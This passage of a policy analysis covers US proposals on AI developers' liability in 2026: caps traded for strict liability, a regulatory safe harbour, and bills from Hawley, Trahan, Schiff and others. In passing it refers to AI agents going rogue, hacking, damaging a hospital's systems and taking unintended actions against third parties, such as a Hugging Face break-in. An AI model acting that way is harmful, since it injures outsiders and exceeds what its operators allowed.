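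The White House has also obtained a safety commitment from developers, signed on 29 September, which states that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely. President Trump called it "morally binding", Roll Call reports, but it has no legal force. A reactor operator, by contrast, can lose its licence for breaking its promises.

### The administration's reliance on existing law

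Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports doubts among legal experts. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, and courts would also have to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who gave the model its instructions. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is unsettled whether developers have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

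Uncertainty about whether victims would win in court weakens deterrence much as a cap does. Suppose a developer does $100 billion of harm and its victims have a one in five chance of winning. On average, the developer would pay $20 billion, the same as if it were certain to lose but had its liability capped at $20 billion.

So a cap in exchange for strict liability could improve on current law. If victims no longer had to prove carelessness and were sure to win, a developer with a $50 billion cap would expect to pay two and a half times as much as it does now. This is probably the best argument for the Price-Anderson trade, because it accounts for the value of the waived defences. The argument holds only if Congress is unwilling to pass strict liability without a cap. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged strict liability for developers at the September hearing.

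The administration has since softened its approach in one respect. On 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and fix the harm. On 12 November it advised agencies to limit "regulatory liability" for at least the next 12 months, according to an unnamed official in Eastland (2026), *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. The task force feared that the threat of punishment was discouraging companies from reporting critical incidents.

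This is closest to a narrow safe harbour. It covers penalties from government agencies, so a hospital could presumably still sue if a rogue agent damaged its systems. Better reporting would also help insurers and other developers. But if agencies excuse the conduct behind a report, and not only what the company reveals in it, a developer could escape punishment for a reckless test by reporting it promptly.

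### The bills of autumn 2026

Congress has mostly moved towards more liability. On 29 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. By 1 October he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced legislation that covers civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

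Recklessness is hard to prove because a victim normally has to show that the company knew about a serious risk and ignored it. A developer that made an honest but careless mistake would not be liable under that standard, though it might be under ordinary negligence law and would be under strict liability. Hawley's standard would therefore help victims only if it added to their existing claims. The criminal part deals with a different gap. Ohm told the senators that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that Congress wrote with human offenders in mind.

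On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

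The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the duties that nuclear operators took on in exchange for a liability cap. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. The outline includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they may deter developers but don't compensate the people harmed.

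The discussion draft that followed goes further. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in is an example. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and a catastrophe could happen before then.

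Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, which makes it the closest of these bills to reactor licensing. Trahan's separate FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Regulators could also use an approval rule like Schiff's to enforce an insurance requirement.

The table shows how the main proposals would change developers' liability.

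| Proposal | Main effect on liability |
|---|---|
| Trout's 2024 plan | A cap, in exchange for strict liability and compulsory insurance |
| CSIS's plan | A federal backstop, held in reserve |
| The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed | A limit on liability for harms involving AI |
| Amodei's waiver | An exemption for some safety talks between companies |
| The task force's November advice | A temporary safe harbour from regulators |
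| Hawley and Murphy's bill | More civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents |
| The CLAIM Act draft | Easier lawsuits against developers |
| The SAFE AI Act draft | Liability for models' unintended actions against outsiders |

Congress could also protect developers without mentioning liability. Many claims against them would arise under state law, so a federal ban on certain state laws could give them partial immunity. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A court might have applied that ban to a state law that imposed strict liability on frontier developers, but probably not to ordinary negligence law, because it applies to everyone.

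By December the main House and Senate bills had dropped that approach. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave stronger state laws in place, so states could go beyond the federal rules while Congress debated liability.
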